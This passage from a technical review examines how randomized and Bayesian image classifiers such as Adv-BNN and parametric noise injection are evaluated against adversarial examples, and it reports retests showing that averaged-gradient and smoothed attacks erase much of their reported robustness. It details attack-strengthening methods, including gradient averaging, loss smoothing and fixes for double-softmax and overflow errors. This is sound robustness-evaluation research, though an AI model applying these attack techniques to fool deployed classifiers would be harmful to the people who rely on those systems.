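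They also proved a version for smooth networks, since real networks aren't linear. This version adds $\frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|$ to the denominator, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. Meeting this condition guarantees a correct answer, but the condition is much stricter than necessary. In their test, the share of pictures that met it fell towards zero as the perturbation grew. The linear condition matched the measured accuracy well for small perturbations.

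More attack draws reduce the random part of δ, which shrinks the angle. When Däubener and Fischer raised the number of attack draws from 1 to 100 or more, accuracy fell on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. But the angle doesn't reach zero even with unlimited attack draws, because the answering network still depends on its own finite set of draws. They conclude that sampling can reduce the attacker's disadvantage but not remove it.

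The toy example, applied to a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 pixel values, assumes that the gradient noise is independent from value to value. An attacker with unlimited draws finds the perturbation that most increases the average loss, but an attacker who knew the draw could follow its gradient and increase its loss about four times as much. Without knowing the draw, nobody can raise the expected loss further, so the difference that remains after perfect averaging is a real benefit of keeping the draw secret. By contrast, the gap between 47% and 100% for a single-draw attack is gradient masking.

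Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, found a large effect of this kind in defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model. Averaging gradients over 10 random draws instead of one lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD by 12 to 13 points in all four defences they tested, to between 41% and 56%. When the attacker knew all the random numbers, the two defences they tested this way lost most of their robustness. A trained-noise network probably gains less from keeping its random numbers secret, because it adds much less randomness than a diffusion model does.

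Däubener and Fischer also found that the number of draws a network averages to answer hardly affects its robustness. When the attack used 100 draws, a Bayesian network for Fashion-MNIST scored 35.8% answering from one draw and 36.5% averaging 100. For a CIFAR-10 network with dropout, the scores were 47.2% and 47.0%. One network, trained as an infinite mixture of models, rose from 44.7% to 48.0%, but its clean accuracy rose by even more. They attribute the small effect on robustness to the margin's gradient: averaging more draws to answer brings it closer to the attack direction but also shortens it, so the expected product of alignment and length stays the same. Combining draws helps on some pictures and hurts on others, so similar overall scores may hide gains and losses that cancel.

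These results may not carry over to parametric noise injection and Adv-BNN, because none of the tested networks was adversarially trained. Adversarial training changes the margins, the gradient sizes and probably the agreement between draws, which are the three quantities in the condition. The Fashion-MNIST networks also had only two hidden layers, and most of the attacks took a single step under a Euclidean bound, although longer attacks and ℓ∞ attacks showed the same effect of attack draws. Däubener and Fischer suggest that the remaining angle may explain why accuracy under parametric noise injection levelled off above that of the deterministic counterpart in long attacks. Those attacks used one draw per step, so the false plateau of the toy example explains the result equally well.

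### How many draws are enough

The number of draws needed varies by network. Athalye and colleagues found 10 sufficient for activation pruning, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as the typical range. An evaluator should raise the number until accuracy stops falling, for example through 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80, using the same images and starting points each time. It is reasonable to stop once two successive doublings change accuracy by less than the sampling error. The evaluator should also sweep the step size separately, because large steps can make accuracy level off too early.

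*DRIFT* (2025) shows why a sweep is necessary. It reports robust accuracy for a random defence under PGD with 5, 10 and 20 draws. At a bound of 1/255, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.06 points, which suggests that the attack was close to full strength. At 8/255, the same change lowered it by 6.34 points, and the total drop from 5 draws to 20 was about 19 points. Tuning the number of draws at the smaller bound would therefore have led to overestimating robustness at the larger one, and even 20 draws were probably too few there.

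A cheaper check is to measure how well the gradients of different draws agree. Let ρ be the average cosine of the angle between two single-draw gradients at the same picture. If each gradient is a common part plus independent noise, the average of $m$ gradients has a cosine with the common part of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}}$$

In the toy example ρ is about 0.04, so 25 draws give a cosine of 0.71 and 100 draws give about 0.9. *DIGN* (2026) reports measurements for a defence designed to make the gradients of different draws nearly perpendicular. Across 100 CIFAR-10 images with 32 draws each, the mean absolute cosine between gradients was 0.43 with noise alone and 0.02 with the full defence. By the formula, 20 draws would give a cosine of 0.97 for the noise-only version but at most 0.54 for the full defence, which would need more than 700 draws to reach 0.97. Training for divergent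 gradients can therefore make a standard 20-draw test much weaker, whether or not the network is harder to fool.

The attack computes one gradient for each draw at every step, and repeats this for each random start. With 100 steps, 20 draws and 5 starts, that makes 10,000 gradients per picture, or 100 million for the CIFAR-10 test set. At 10,000 gradients a second, this takes just under three hours. With 100 draws it takes about 14 hours. That is practical for the small networks in this field, but not for diffusion models. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence gains no robustness merely because attacking it takes longer, so when compute is limited, it is better to test fewer pictures than to use fewer draws.

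If the noise is added to the activations or the input, the evaluator can put several copies of an image in one batch and get a different draw for each. But the weight noise in parametric noise injection is the same for the whole batch, so each draw needs a separate pass.

Scoring an attack requires draws beyond those used to carry it out. *Stochastic Security* recommends estimating the averaged prediction accurately before declaring an attack successful, and found about 150 draws sufficient for its defence. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes saving the final pictures and scoring them separately with as many draws as desired, so the attack needn't be repeated. For one defence this took 27 seconds per picture, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation. Rescoring pictures from an earlier attack in the same way gave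 substantially higher accuracy than the figure reported from the attack itself.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, the usual test for deterministic networks, must be changed to handle randomness. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each step of Auto-PGD. They also changed the Square attack to accept a random change only if it lowered the target loss averaged over 20 passes. They left out the attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, because its pictures lie so close to the decision boundary that the network often classifies them correctly again on a new random draw.

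Croce and Hein used this version of the attack on nine published results for random defences and found lower accuracy than reported in all nine. The smallest drop was from 51.5% to 45.6%, for a random ensemble of ResNets. One adversarially trained defence fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. Averaging can't explain all of these drops. For six of the nine results, randomness had so little influence that they attacked the least random version of the network without averaging and reused the resulting pictures on the other versions.

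Most evaluators run a narrower program than the one in the paper. In Croce and Hein's published code, *AutoAttack* (2020), the setting for random networks runs Auto-PGD twice, once with the usual cross-entropy loss and once with a loss based on differences between class scores. Each run uses 20 draws per step and no restarts. This setting omits the Square attack, so the whole test relies on gradients. Users have to select it themselves, although since 2021 the code has automatically checked for cases where the standard version may be unsuitable.

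Another weakness is how the code determines that an attack has succeeded. Torchattacks, a library with its own copy of Auto-PGD, averages the gradients over all the draws but checks the prediction from only the last one. If that prediction is wrong at any step, the program records the attack as successful, so the attacker gets a new chance at every step. The program also uses the loss from the last draw to decide when to reduce the step size, so chance affects the search as well.

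Buntender's *Fixed evaluation of models with random defenses*, a correction submitted to the AutoAttack project in 2024, reports that AutoAttack chooses its final pictures on the basis of one evaluation. If the network misclassifies a picture by chance, this inflates the success rate and stops the program from trying later attacks that might have found a more reliable adversarial example. The network can then look too robust when the chosen pictures are scored with fresh random draws. The correction evaluates each candidate several times and keeps the one that fools the network most often. Buntender recommends it for testing random networks because it reduces the risk of overestimating their robustness. As of September 2025, the project had not adopted it, and the project's code had not changed since May 2024.

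AutoAttack's random setting therefore isn't necessarily the strongest available test. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* found that plain PGD with averaged gradients generally succeeded more often than AutoAttack against diffusion-based defences at 8/255. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a random network kept 76.6% accuracy under the random setting and 76.1% under 100 steps of PGD with only 5 draws per gradient. Examples transferred from other networks suggested that a stronger attack could lower the AutoAttack figure, so the paper doesn't present it as a worst case.

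RobustBench avoids the problem by excluding random networks from its leaderboard. It accepts only defences that have a deterministic forward pass, have gradients that are generally not zero and don't run an optimisation loop to produce an answer. Its stated reason is that other defences often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness, except for those with provable guarantees. Its software page still listed these restrictions in May 2026. Networks that draw fresh noise for each prediction, such as parametric noise injection and Adv-BNN, therefore can't get a standard ranking, and the evidence about them comes from individual researchers who retested them.

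## Measuring how much of the reported robustness disappears

The gain from learned randomness is the random network's robust accuracy minus that of a deterministic baseline, and either number can mislead. A single-draw attack overstates the accuracy of the random network, and a poorly tuned baseline understates what adversarial training achieves alone. Let $R_1$ be the random network's robust accuracy under a single-draw attack and $R_m$ its accuracy under an averaged-gradient attack. Let $B_0$ be the published baseline and $B$ a baseline that someone has tuned as carefully as the random network. Then

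$$R_m - B = (R_1 - B_0) - (R_1 - R_m) - (B - B_0)$$

The remaining gain, on the left side, equals the published gain minus what averaging removes and what the better baseline removes.

### Adv-BNN on STL-10

Zimmermann published the missing measurements for Adv-BNN in July 2019. Using the STL-10 network that Liu and colleagues had released, he reproduced its published accuracy under their single-draw attack, then averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. The attacks ran for 150 steps, and the network averaged 40 draws to classify each picture. He also tuned the training settings of the deterministic network until it beat the published baseline. All figures below are in percentage points.

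| | Bound 0.035 | Bound 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Published gain of Adv-BNN | 37.6 − 27.4 = 10.2 | 21.1 − 7.0 = 14.1 |
| Removed by averaging gradients | 37.6 − 30.3 = 7.3 | 21.1 − 8.6 = 12.5 |
| Removed by the better baseline | 30.6 − 27.4 = 3.2 | 10.8 − 7.0 = 3.8 |
| Gain left | −0.3 | −2.2 |

Averaging removed 72% of the published gain at the smaller bound and 89% at the larger one. The remaining gains of 2.9 and 1.6 points over the published baseline disappeared against the better baseline.

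These sums leave out clean accuracy. The tuned baseline, a deterministic network that matches Adv-BNN's robustness at 0.035, classifies only 53.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 59.9% for Adv-BNN and 63.2% for the published baseline. A classifier that used the published baseline 65% of the time and the tuned one otherwise would have the same clean accuracy as Adv-BNN. Its robust accuracy would be at least 28.5% at 0.035 and 8.3% at 0.07, because the attacker needs one perturbation that fools both networks. Adv-BNN leads this mixture by at most 1.8 and 0.3 points, respectively.

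Zimmermann also trained Adv-BNN on averaged attacks. Under the averaged attack, this network scored 31.2% at the smaller bound and 13.4% at the larger, against 30.6% and 10.8% for the tuned baseline, and its clean accuracy was nearly the same as the baseline's at 53.2%. He concedes that the choice of training settings could explain so small an advantage. STL-10 has 8,000 test images, so the standard error of a difference between two networks near 30% is about 0.7 points, and the 0.6-point lead at the smaller bound is within sampling error. The 2.6-point lead at the larger bound exceeds sampling error, but each figure comes from a single training run. For comparison, *DIGN* reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points over three training runs for the robust accuracy of deterministic CIFAR-10 networks.

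One entry in Zimmermann's table looks like a copying error. The retrained network has 31.2% accuracy under the averaged attack at 0.035 and also 31.2% under the single-draw attack at 0.07. The second figure is more doubtful, because it implies that doubling the bound lowered the network's accuracy under the single-draw attack by only 7 points, compared with 16.5 for the original Adv-BNN. The comparison with the baseline doesn't use that entry.

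Zimmermann also doesn't state how many draws he averaged for each gradient, and he did extra tuning on the baseline but not on the released Adv-BNN. His single-draw figures are identical to the published ones, although his attack ran for 150 steps and the original for 20. If he copied them, a little of the drop attributed to averaging in the table may come from the extra steps.

He left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, so the evidence for those datasets is thinner. Doan and colleagues reported 37.7% for Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 with ten draws per step at a bound of 0.035, down from the published 45.4%. Averaging thus removes 7.7 points of a 14.3-point gain. The remaining 6.6 points are relative to the 2018 baseline, which nobody had retuned, and on STL-10 tuning was worth three to four points. Jeddi and colleagues averaged 80 draws per step and measured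 51.19% for Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 and 48.65% for parametric noise injection (PNI). Their test compared random designs only with each other, so it doesn't measure the gain over adversarial training alone. Both figures are close to the 47.8% that Amini and colleagues measured for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18.

### Parametric noise injection on ImageNet

Popovic and colleagues retested PNI in 2022 and trained a deterministic baseline for every comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with noise on either the weights or the layer outputs. They also fine-tuned DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size already trained on ImageNet, for 20 epochs on all 1,000 classes, with noise on some of its weights. They varied how many values share a noise coefficient and used bounds of 2/255 and 4/255, which made 16 noisy networks in all. They attacked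 the networks with ten-step PGD and five restarts. For the averaged version of the attack, they used 25 draws per step on ResNet-50 and 5 on DeiT-S.

The table gives their results at 4/255. The last column compares accuracy under the averaged attack with the baseline.

| Network and placement of noise | One coefficient for each | Clean | PGD, single draw | PGD, averaged | Difference from baseline |
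|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | – | 78.1% | 50.9% | – | – |
| ResNet-50, weights | Layer | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% | −6.4 |
| ResNet-50, weights | Channel | 82.5% | 60.4% | 42.6% | −8.3 |
| ResNet-50, weights | Single weight | 79.8% | 63.4% | 48.0% | −2.9 |
| ResNet-50, outputs | Layer | 82.1% | 55.1% | 42.6% | −8.3 |
| ResNet-50, outputs | Channel | 81.9% | 55.9% | 43.3% | −7.6 |
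| DeiT-S, no noise | – | 65.0% | 27.2% | – | – |
| DeiT-S, weights | Layer | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% | −1.3 |
| DeiT-S, weights | Channel | 67.4% | 30.2% | 26.1% | −1.1 |
| DeiT-S, weights | Single weight | 67.0% | 30.0% | 26.1% | −1.1 |

With one coefficient per layer, the default of Rakin and colleagues, the ResNet-50 appeared to gain 9.7 points under single-draw PGD (60.60% against 50.94%). Under averaged PGD, its accuracy dropped by 16.1 points, to 6.4 points below the baseline. The results at 2/255 were similar, with ResNet-50 falling 2.7 to 6.4 points below its baseline and DeiT-S less than two points. All 16 noisy networks had higher clean accuracy than their baselines and beat them under single-draw PGD, but fell below them under averaged PGD.

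The networks would have looked more robust under a weaker averaged attack. When Popovic and colleagues averaged the gradient but took only one step, seven of the 16 networks still beat their baselines, including all six versions of DeiT-S.

The drop between the two PGD columns is strong evidence of gradient masking, since the attacks differ only in the averaging. The exact size of the deficits is less certain. Popovic and colleagues kept the strongest of five restarts. If they judged each restart by one random pass, a noisy network had five chances to make an error by bad luck, while the deterministic baseline had none. This could explain the deficits of one or two points on DeiT-S, but is less likely to explain the eight points on ResNet-50. Five draws per step may also be too few for DeiT-S, in which case its true accuracy is lower than measured. For the defence in *DRIFT*, increasing the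 draws from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 5.8 points at 1/255 and about 19 at 4/255, but that defence is designed to make gradients diverge between draws, so PNI should lose less.

To save computation, Popovic and colleagues also used a faster form of adversarial training than Rakin and colleagues did, with one large step per picture instead of seven small ones. Their baselines were trained the same way, so the comparison is fair, but PNI might do better on these photographs with full PGD training.

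### Why the five-sign checklist missed the problem

Rakin and colleagues had defended PNI partly by checking it against five signs of gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues had listed in 2018:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Attacks without a perturbation bound don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
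- A larger perturbation bound doesn't raise the success rate.

Each sign is a case where gradients help the attacker less than they should. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and more, so if it does worse, the gradients along its path must be misleading. An attack without a bound can replace the picture completely, so if it still fails, its search can't reach pictures that clearly belong to another class.

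The signs appear when gradients are useless or point the wrong way. Noise in a network usually does something milder, leaving gradients that are right somewhat more often than wrong. The toy example of single-draw PGD, in which the loss is linear and the attack with steps of ε/4 achieves 47% of the worst-case loss increase, shows none of the five signs:

- A single full-size step achieves only about 16%, so the iterative attack is better.
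- A black-box attack has to estimate gradients from outputs that contain the same noise.
- The loss rises in proportion to the bound. A larger bound therefore helps, and with no bound the attack always succeeds.
- Random sampling makes no progress on average, because it moves each pixel value up as often as down.

The attack loses half its strength and the checklist reports nothing wrong.

Popovic and colleagues' figures suggest that the one-step comparison is more sensitive when the single step uses averaged gradients. On the ResNet-50 with one coefficient per layer at 4/255, one step with averaged gradients reduced accuracy to 60.64%, and ten steps with single-draw gradients reduced it to 60.60%. With one coefficient per weight, the single averaged step lowered accuracy further than the ten steps did (62.86% against 63.40%). An iterative attack that gains nothing over one such step is a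 clear warning, but an evaluator sees it only after averaging the gradients.

Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs may not cover every case of masking. But Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers, including those on PNI and Learn2Perturb, that took the absence of the signs as evidence that masking wasn't the main source of robustness. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged-gradient attacks to the checklist, but warn that even these may still miss some masking.

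### Why noise can leave a network weaker than its baseline

If the noise had no effect, some of the 16 ImageNet networks should have ended slightly above their baselines and others slightly below. Popovic and colleagues document the deficit but don't test its cause.

One possible explanation, inferred rather than tested, is that noise weakens the attack in training as well as in testing. PNI computes each adversarial training example from gradients that each use a single noise draw, then updates the weights under a different draw. The misalignment that Däubener and Fischer analysed for test-time attacks should therefore also arise in training, so the noisy network would train on weaker examples than its baseline. In the toy example, a single step of 1.25ε from a random starting point, as in fast adversarial training, achieves 86% of the worst-case loss increase on a noise-free network and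 14% with single-draw gradients. The noise level in that example is an assumption, so only the direction of the effect carries over.

Training the noise strength could make this worse, because noise that makes the training attacks miss lowers the loss and so raises α.

A network that learns from milder examples should resemble one trained at a smaller bound, with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy. The ImageNet results fit this closely. Clean accuracy rose in every noisy network, and the networks where it rose most tended to fall furthest below the baseline in robust accuracy. At 4/255, the ResNet-50 with one coefficient per weight gained 1.6 points of clean accuracy and was 2.9 points below the baseline in robust accuracy. With one coefficient per channel, it gained 4.4 points and was 8.3 below. The same ordering holds almost without exception at 2/255 and among the DeiT-S networks.

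A shortage of capacity can't be the main cause here, because it should lower clean accuracy too. Noise could still use up some capacity, since the network has to work under every draw, and Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training already needs large networks.

Zimmermann's retrained Adv-BNN is a partial test of whether single-draw attacks are too mild for training. If they are, training on averaged attacks should lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy. Clean accuracy fell from 59.9% to 53.2%, and accuracy under the averaged attack rose from 30.3% to 31.2% at a bound of 0.035 and from 8.6% to 13.4% at 0.07. At the larger bound, this turned a 2.2-point deficit into a 2.6-point lead.

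All three changes go in the predicted direction, but the smallest is within the sampling error. Zimmermann produced a similar trade-off on the deterministic network by changing only its training settings, which lowered clean accuracy by 9.3 points and raised robustness by 3.2 and 3.8 points. He doesn't state whether the retrained Adv-BNN also used the new settings, so the settings could explain part of the result. A cleaner test would retrain the ImageNet networks on averaged attacks and change nothing else.

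*DIGN*, from November 2026, includes a useful control that adds Gaussian noise of fixed strength to the input instead of learned noise. A network trained from scratch with this noise and some small extra layers had 84.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 82.2% for the deterministic baseline. Under 20-step PGD, it scored 49.5% with 20 noise draws per step, against 50.3% for the baseline. Under AutoAttack, it scored 46.0% against 47.0%, though the two networks faced different versions of the attack. These are averages over three training runs, and the noisy network again had slightly higher clean accuracy and slightly lower robustness.

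This control also limits how much the training attack can explain. The main method in *DIGN* averages gradients over four draws at each step of its training attack. In the control network, the gradients of different draws had an average cosine of 0.51, so averaging four gives a gradient with a cosine of about 0.9 to the common direction. If the control was also trained on four-draw attacks, those attacks were fairly accurate, and mild training examples are unlikely to fully explain its one-point deficit.

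### Retests of parametric noise injection on CIFAR-10

PNI's published gains were on CIFAR-10, with much smaller images and networks than in the ImageNet retest. In 2020, Dziedzic and Krishnan compared PNI with plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and on images of house numbers, using the original ResNet-20 and seven-step PGD training. They averaged gradients when attacking the random networks and ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, PNI matched adversarial training at most distortion levels and did slightly better at large ones.

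On the original architecture, PNI's advantage mostly disappears under this attack, but the network isn't clearly weaker. The result may differ from ImageNet because full PGD training takes seven steps with new noise each time, which averages out some of the errors that a single step keeps. The Carlini–Wagner attack also measures distance instead of accuracy at a fixed bound, so the two retests aren't directly comparable.

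Averaging may not be enough, however. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, argue that noisy networks also have a jagged loss surface. On such a surface, even an exact gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood of the picture and can be wrong one attack step away. Their attack therefore averages over nearby pictures as well as over draws. At each step it makes $k$ copies of the current picture $x_t$, adds Gaussian noise $\eta_i$ to each, and computes gradients under $m$ draws for every copy:

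$$\frac{1}{km}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta_{ij},\, x_t+\eta_i,\, y)$$

This estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each picture is the average loss over nearby pictures. Besides PNI and Learn2Perturb, they tested SE-SNN, which has learned noise only in its second-to-last layer, and WCA, their own earlier design, which uses correlated noise. All four were ResNet-18s. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a ten-step attack at 8/255.

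| Gradients averaged over | PNI | Learn2Perturb | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single-draw PGD) | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
| 16 draws | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| 16 nearby pictures | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 draws for each of 16 nearby pictures | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

For PNI, averaging over draws removed only 1.5 points and averaging over nearby pictures removed 1.9, but doing both removed 15.8. Someone who tested PNI only by averaging over 16 draws would have concluded that it hardly masks gradients.

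Eustratiadis and colleagues attribute the large drop under the combined attack to smoothing. Their evidence doesn't quite establish this, because the combined attack computes 256 gradients per step and the others only 16. They found that up to 32 draws without smoothing didn't match the combined attack, but a fair control would use 256 draws at a single picture. Smoothing did reduce the accuracy of a deterministic defence with discontinuous activation functions from 58.0% to 33.1%, so a rough loss surface can mislead attacks even without noise.

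Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) found in *GradDiv* that averaged gradients make a less effective attack when the individual gradients point in more scattered directions. The small drop with 16 draws could therefore mean either that the draws agree so well that averaging is unnecessary, or that they disagree so much that 16 aren't enough. The further fall to 34.8% makes the second explanation more plausible for this network.

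These results are harder to turn into a gain or loss relative to adversarial training. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained the random networks and note that their accuracies may differ from the published ones. They didn't run the same attack on an adversarially trained deterministic network. For comparison, they plotted the loss surfaces of nine leading deterministic networks from RobustBench. These surfaces are smooth, so smoothing would probably do little against those networks.

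Their PNI network also behaved differently from the original under longer attacks. Its accuracy fell from 49.4% to 31.4% when they extended PGD from 10 to 100 steps, and to 13.7% when they also added smoothing. Rakin and colleagues had seen accuracy level off after about 40 steps on the same architecture, with PNI still ahead of adversarial training. Either the retrained network was less robust, or the longer attack in 2018 was weaker than it looked. The 34.8% and 13.7% are therefore better evidence about this retrained network than about PNI in general.

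The same paper further weakens one of Rakin and colleagues' arguments against masking, which is that PNI resists the black-box attack ZOO. With smoothing, ZOO reduced PNI's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.1% to 54.3%.

### Retests of related random defences

Croce and Hein didn't test PNI or Adv-BNN in 2020, but two of the random defences they tested combine noise with adversarial training. They also retested the network of Mądry and colleagues, which allows a rough version of the same calculation. That network had a published robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255 and scored 44.0% under AutoAttack.

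The random ensemble of ResNets, which uses injected noise, fell from 51.5% to 45.6% accuracy in the retest. Its lead over Mądry and colleagues' network shrank from 4.4 points to 1.5, and its clean accuracy was lower (82.4% against 87.1%). The adversarially trained ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest, fell to 26.3%, and its published lead of 5.8 points became a deficit of 17.7. This shows that an adversarially trained random defence can end far below ordinary adversarial training, but these differences don't isolate the effect of randomness because the architectures differ and the retest changed more than the averaging.

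In *DIGN*, adding input noise only at test time lowered the deterministic baseline from 47.0% to 39.0% under AutoAttack.

Accuracy under averaged attacks is still only an upper limit on robust accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that averaging improved the attack on diffusion-based defences but still left a mismatch with the best attack direction. Perturbations computed under different fixed random numbers had an average correlation of only 0.08, and the averaged gradient did only marginally better. The draws of a PNI network should agree far more closely, because they share their trained weights and differ only by the added noise. The 5 to 25 draws in the ImageNet retest and the 16 in the CIFAR-10 retest may still be too few, and more draws could only lower the random networks' scores, while their deterministic baselines would not change.

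## Checking what the Bayesian part contributes on its own

The retests of Adv-BNN measured what a distribution over the weights adds to adversarial training. To find out whether the distribution protects a network by itself, an evaluator needs to compare a Bayesian network with a deterministic one, both trained only on clean pictures. Without this comparison, as Feng and colleagues note in *Attacking Bayes*, the robustness that Adv-BNN kept in Zimmermann's attack might come entirely from the adversarial training.

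Rakin and colleagues ran this control for parametric noise injection. When they trained the network on clean pictures, it lost nearly all its noise and had no robustness. A Bayesian network keeps its noise because losing it would increase the KL term, and there is a theoretical argument that such a network should resist attacks without adversarial training.

### Why the average gradient might vanish

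Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argued in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, averaged over the posterior, is zero in the limit of infinite width and unlimited training data.

Their argument assumes that real pictures lie on a thin surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all pixel values. In the limit, a trained network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so the loss doesn't change along it and any remaining gradient is perpendicular to it. The training data all lie on the surface, so they don't determine how the network behaves off it. For any weights that give a gradient $v$ at some picture, other weights give the same answers on all real pictures but the gradient $-v$. If the prior favours neither, the two gradients cancel in the average over weights.

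A small example shows the effect. Suppose an input has two coordinates, every real input has $x_2 = 0$, and each draw computes the score

$$s_w(x) = g(x_1) + w\,x_2$$

where a positive score means class 1. The data don't constrain $w$, so with a symmetric prior it stays symmetric around zero. An attacker who knows $w$ can flip that draw's answer by changing $x_2$. The average score remains $g(x_1)$ whatever the attacker does to $x_2$. This protects only a network that averages many draws. If the network answers from one draw, a large change to $x_2$ makes it wrong almost half the time.

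### Where the assumptions fail

A zero gradient at the original picture doesn't guarantee robustness nearby. If every draw in the example also contained the term $-c\,x_2^2$, the average gradient at $x_2 = 0$ would still be zero, but a large enough change to $x_2$ would flip the sign of the average. PGD with a random start would find this change, because the gradient is zero only at $x_2 = 0$.

The cancellation also requires opposite gradients to be equally probable, and the existence of an opposite set of weights doesn't ensure that. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and prove a version of it. They use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by a similarity measure $K$ between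 inputs. Its average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training pictures $x_i$. If $K(x, x_i) = k(x \cdot x_i)$, the slope in a direction $v$ is

$$\sum_i a_i\,k'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i)$$

This is zero if $v$ is perpendicular to every training picture. The proof therefore requires the data manifold to be a linear subspace. Photographs don't form one, since the sum of two photographs is rarely a plausible photograph. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the terms to cancel approximately on curved surfaces if only nearby training pictures influence each prediction.

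The infinite-width limit is a further problem because real image classifiers learn features. According to *Beyond NNGP* (2026), networks in this limit do not, and Bayesian inference reduces to regression with a fixed similarity measure.

The theory also assumes the exact posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples whose distribution approaches the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but it is practical only for networks with up to a few hundred thousand weights. Larger networks need approximations such as the factorised Gaussians of Adv-BNN. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously tell how close a real network is to the limit. They also point out that a tiny gradient can still guide an attack that uses only its sign.

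### The first measurements and the errors behind them

Carbone and colleagues tested Bayesian networks on 500 pictures each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, allowing attacks to change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They averaged gradients over 250 draws and compared FGSM and 15-step PGD with an attack that randomly moves every pixel up or down by 0.1.

| Dataset and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
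|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They took these results to confirm that the gradients vanish. But random changes did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows, so the PGD figures can't be the true robust accuracy. PGD also did less damage than its one-step version in three rows. Two years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had listed both results among their five warning signs of gradient masking.

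Feng and colleagues examined the code and found several errors. One was the double softmax that they also found in Wicker and colleagues' code. It arises because a Bayesian network outputs probabilities, while standard attack software expects raw scores and applies its own softmax. With ten classes, the loss then always lies between 1.46 and 2.46. An evaluator can detect the error by checking whether the loss is close to zero, as it should be, on a picture that the network classifies correctly with near certainty.

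This error alone need not make PGD fail, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. When the network is confident and correct, the faulty gradient points in the same direction as the correct one and is about 15% smaller. Feng and colleagues corrected the errors together, so their results don't show the effect of each one.

A numerical problem probably did more harm. The networks produced very large raw scores, and Feng and colleagues found that the resulting overflow set the gradient to zero for a large fraction of pictures. In 32-bit arithmetic, a softmax probability becomes exactly zero once its score is more than about 104 below the highest. If this happens to every wrong class, the gradient is zero and PGD does not change the picture. An evaluator can catch this by counting zero gradients at each step or by checking whether the attacked pictures differ from the originals. Feng and colleagues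 divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the attacked pictures on the unscaled network. They also used the gradient for the averaged prediction instead of the average of the individual gradients.

With these changes, the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST under PGD was 2.19%, compared with the 97.0% Carbone and colleagues reported. For variational inference it was 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. The corrections don't account for the whole drop, because Feng and colleagues also raised the bound from 0.1 to 0.3 and the number of steps from 15 to 40.

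They found different mistakes in the attack used to test a Bayesian network that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, which was trained with an extra penalty meant to make it robust. The attack computed its gradient from one random draw, although the network averaged its predictions over several. It also used a step size of at least 10,000, so every step moved pixel values from one edge of the allowed range to the other. An evaluator would notice that accuracy falls when the attack uses more draws per step, and that nearly every pixel value is exactly at the bound after each step. Fixing these errors and a double softmax reduced accuracy under 15-step PGD on MNIST from 11.38% to 4.22% at a bound of 0.16, and from 3.64% to 0.04% at 0.3.

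### Bayesian networks under a working attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with HMC and three approximate methods. Monte Carlo dropout keeps randomly switching off units at test time. Parameter-space variational inference is the factorised Gaussian method that Adv-BNN builds on, and function-space variational inference fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used four-layer networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. They attacked the networks using 40-step PGD with 10 draws per step, and averaged 100 draws to classify each picture. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

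| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% / 0.6% | 92.3% / 6.7% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% / 0.5% | 93.0% / 5.4% | 94.1% / 4.2% |
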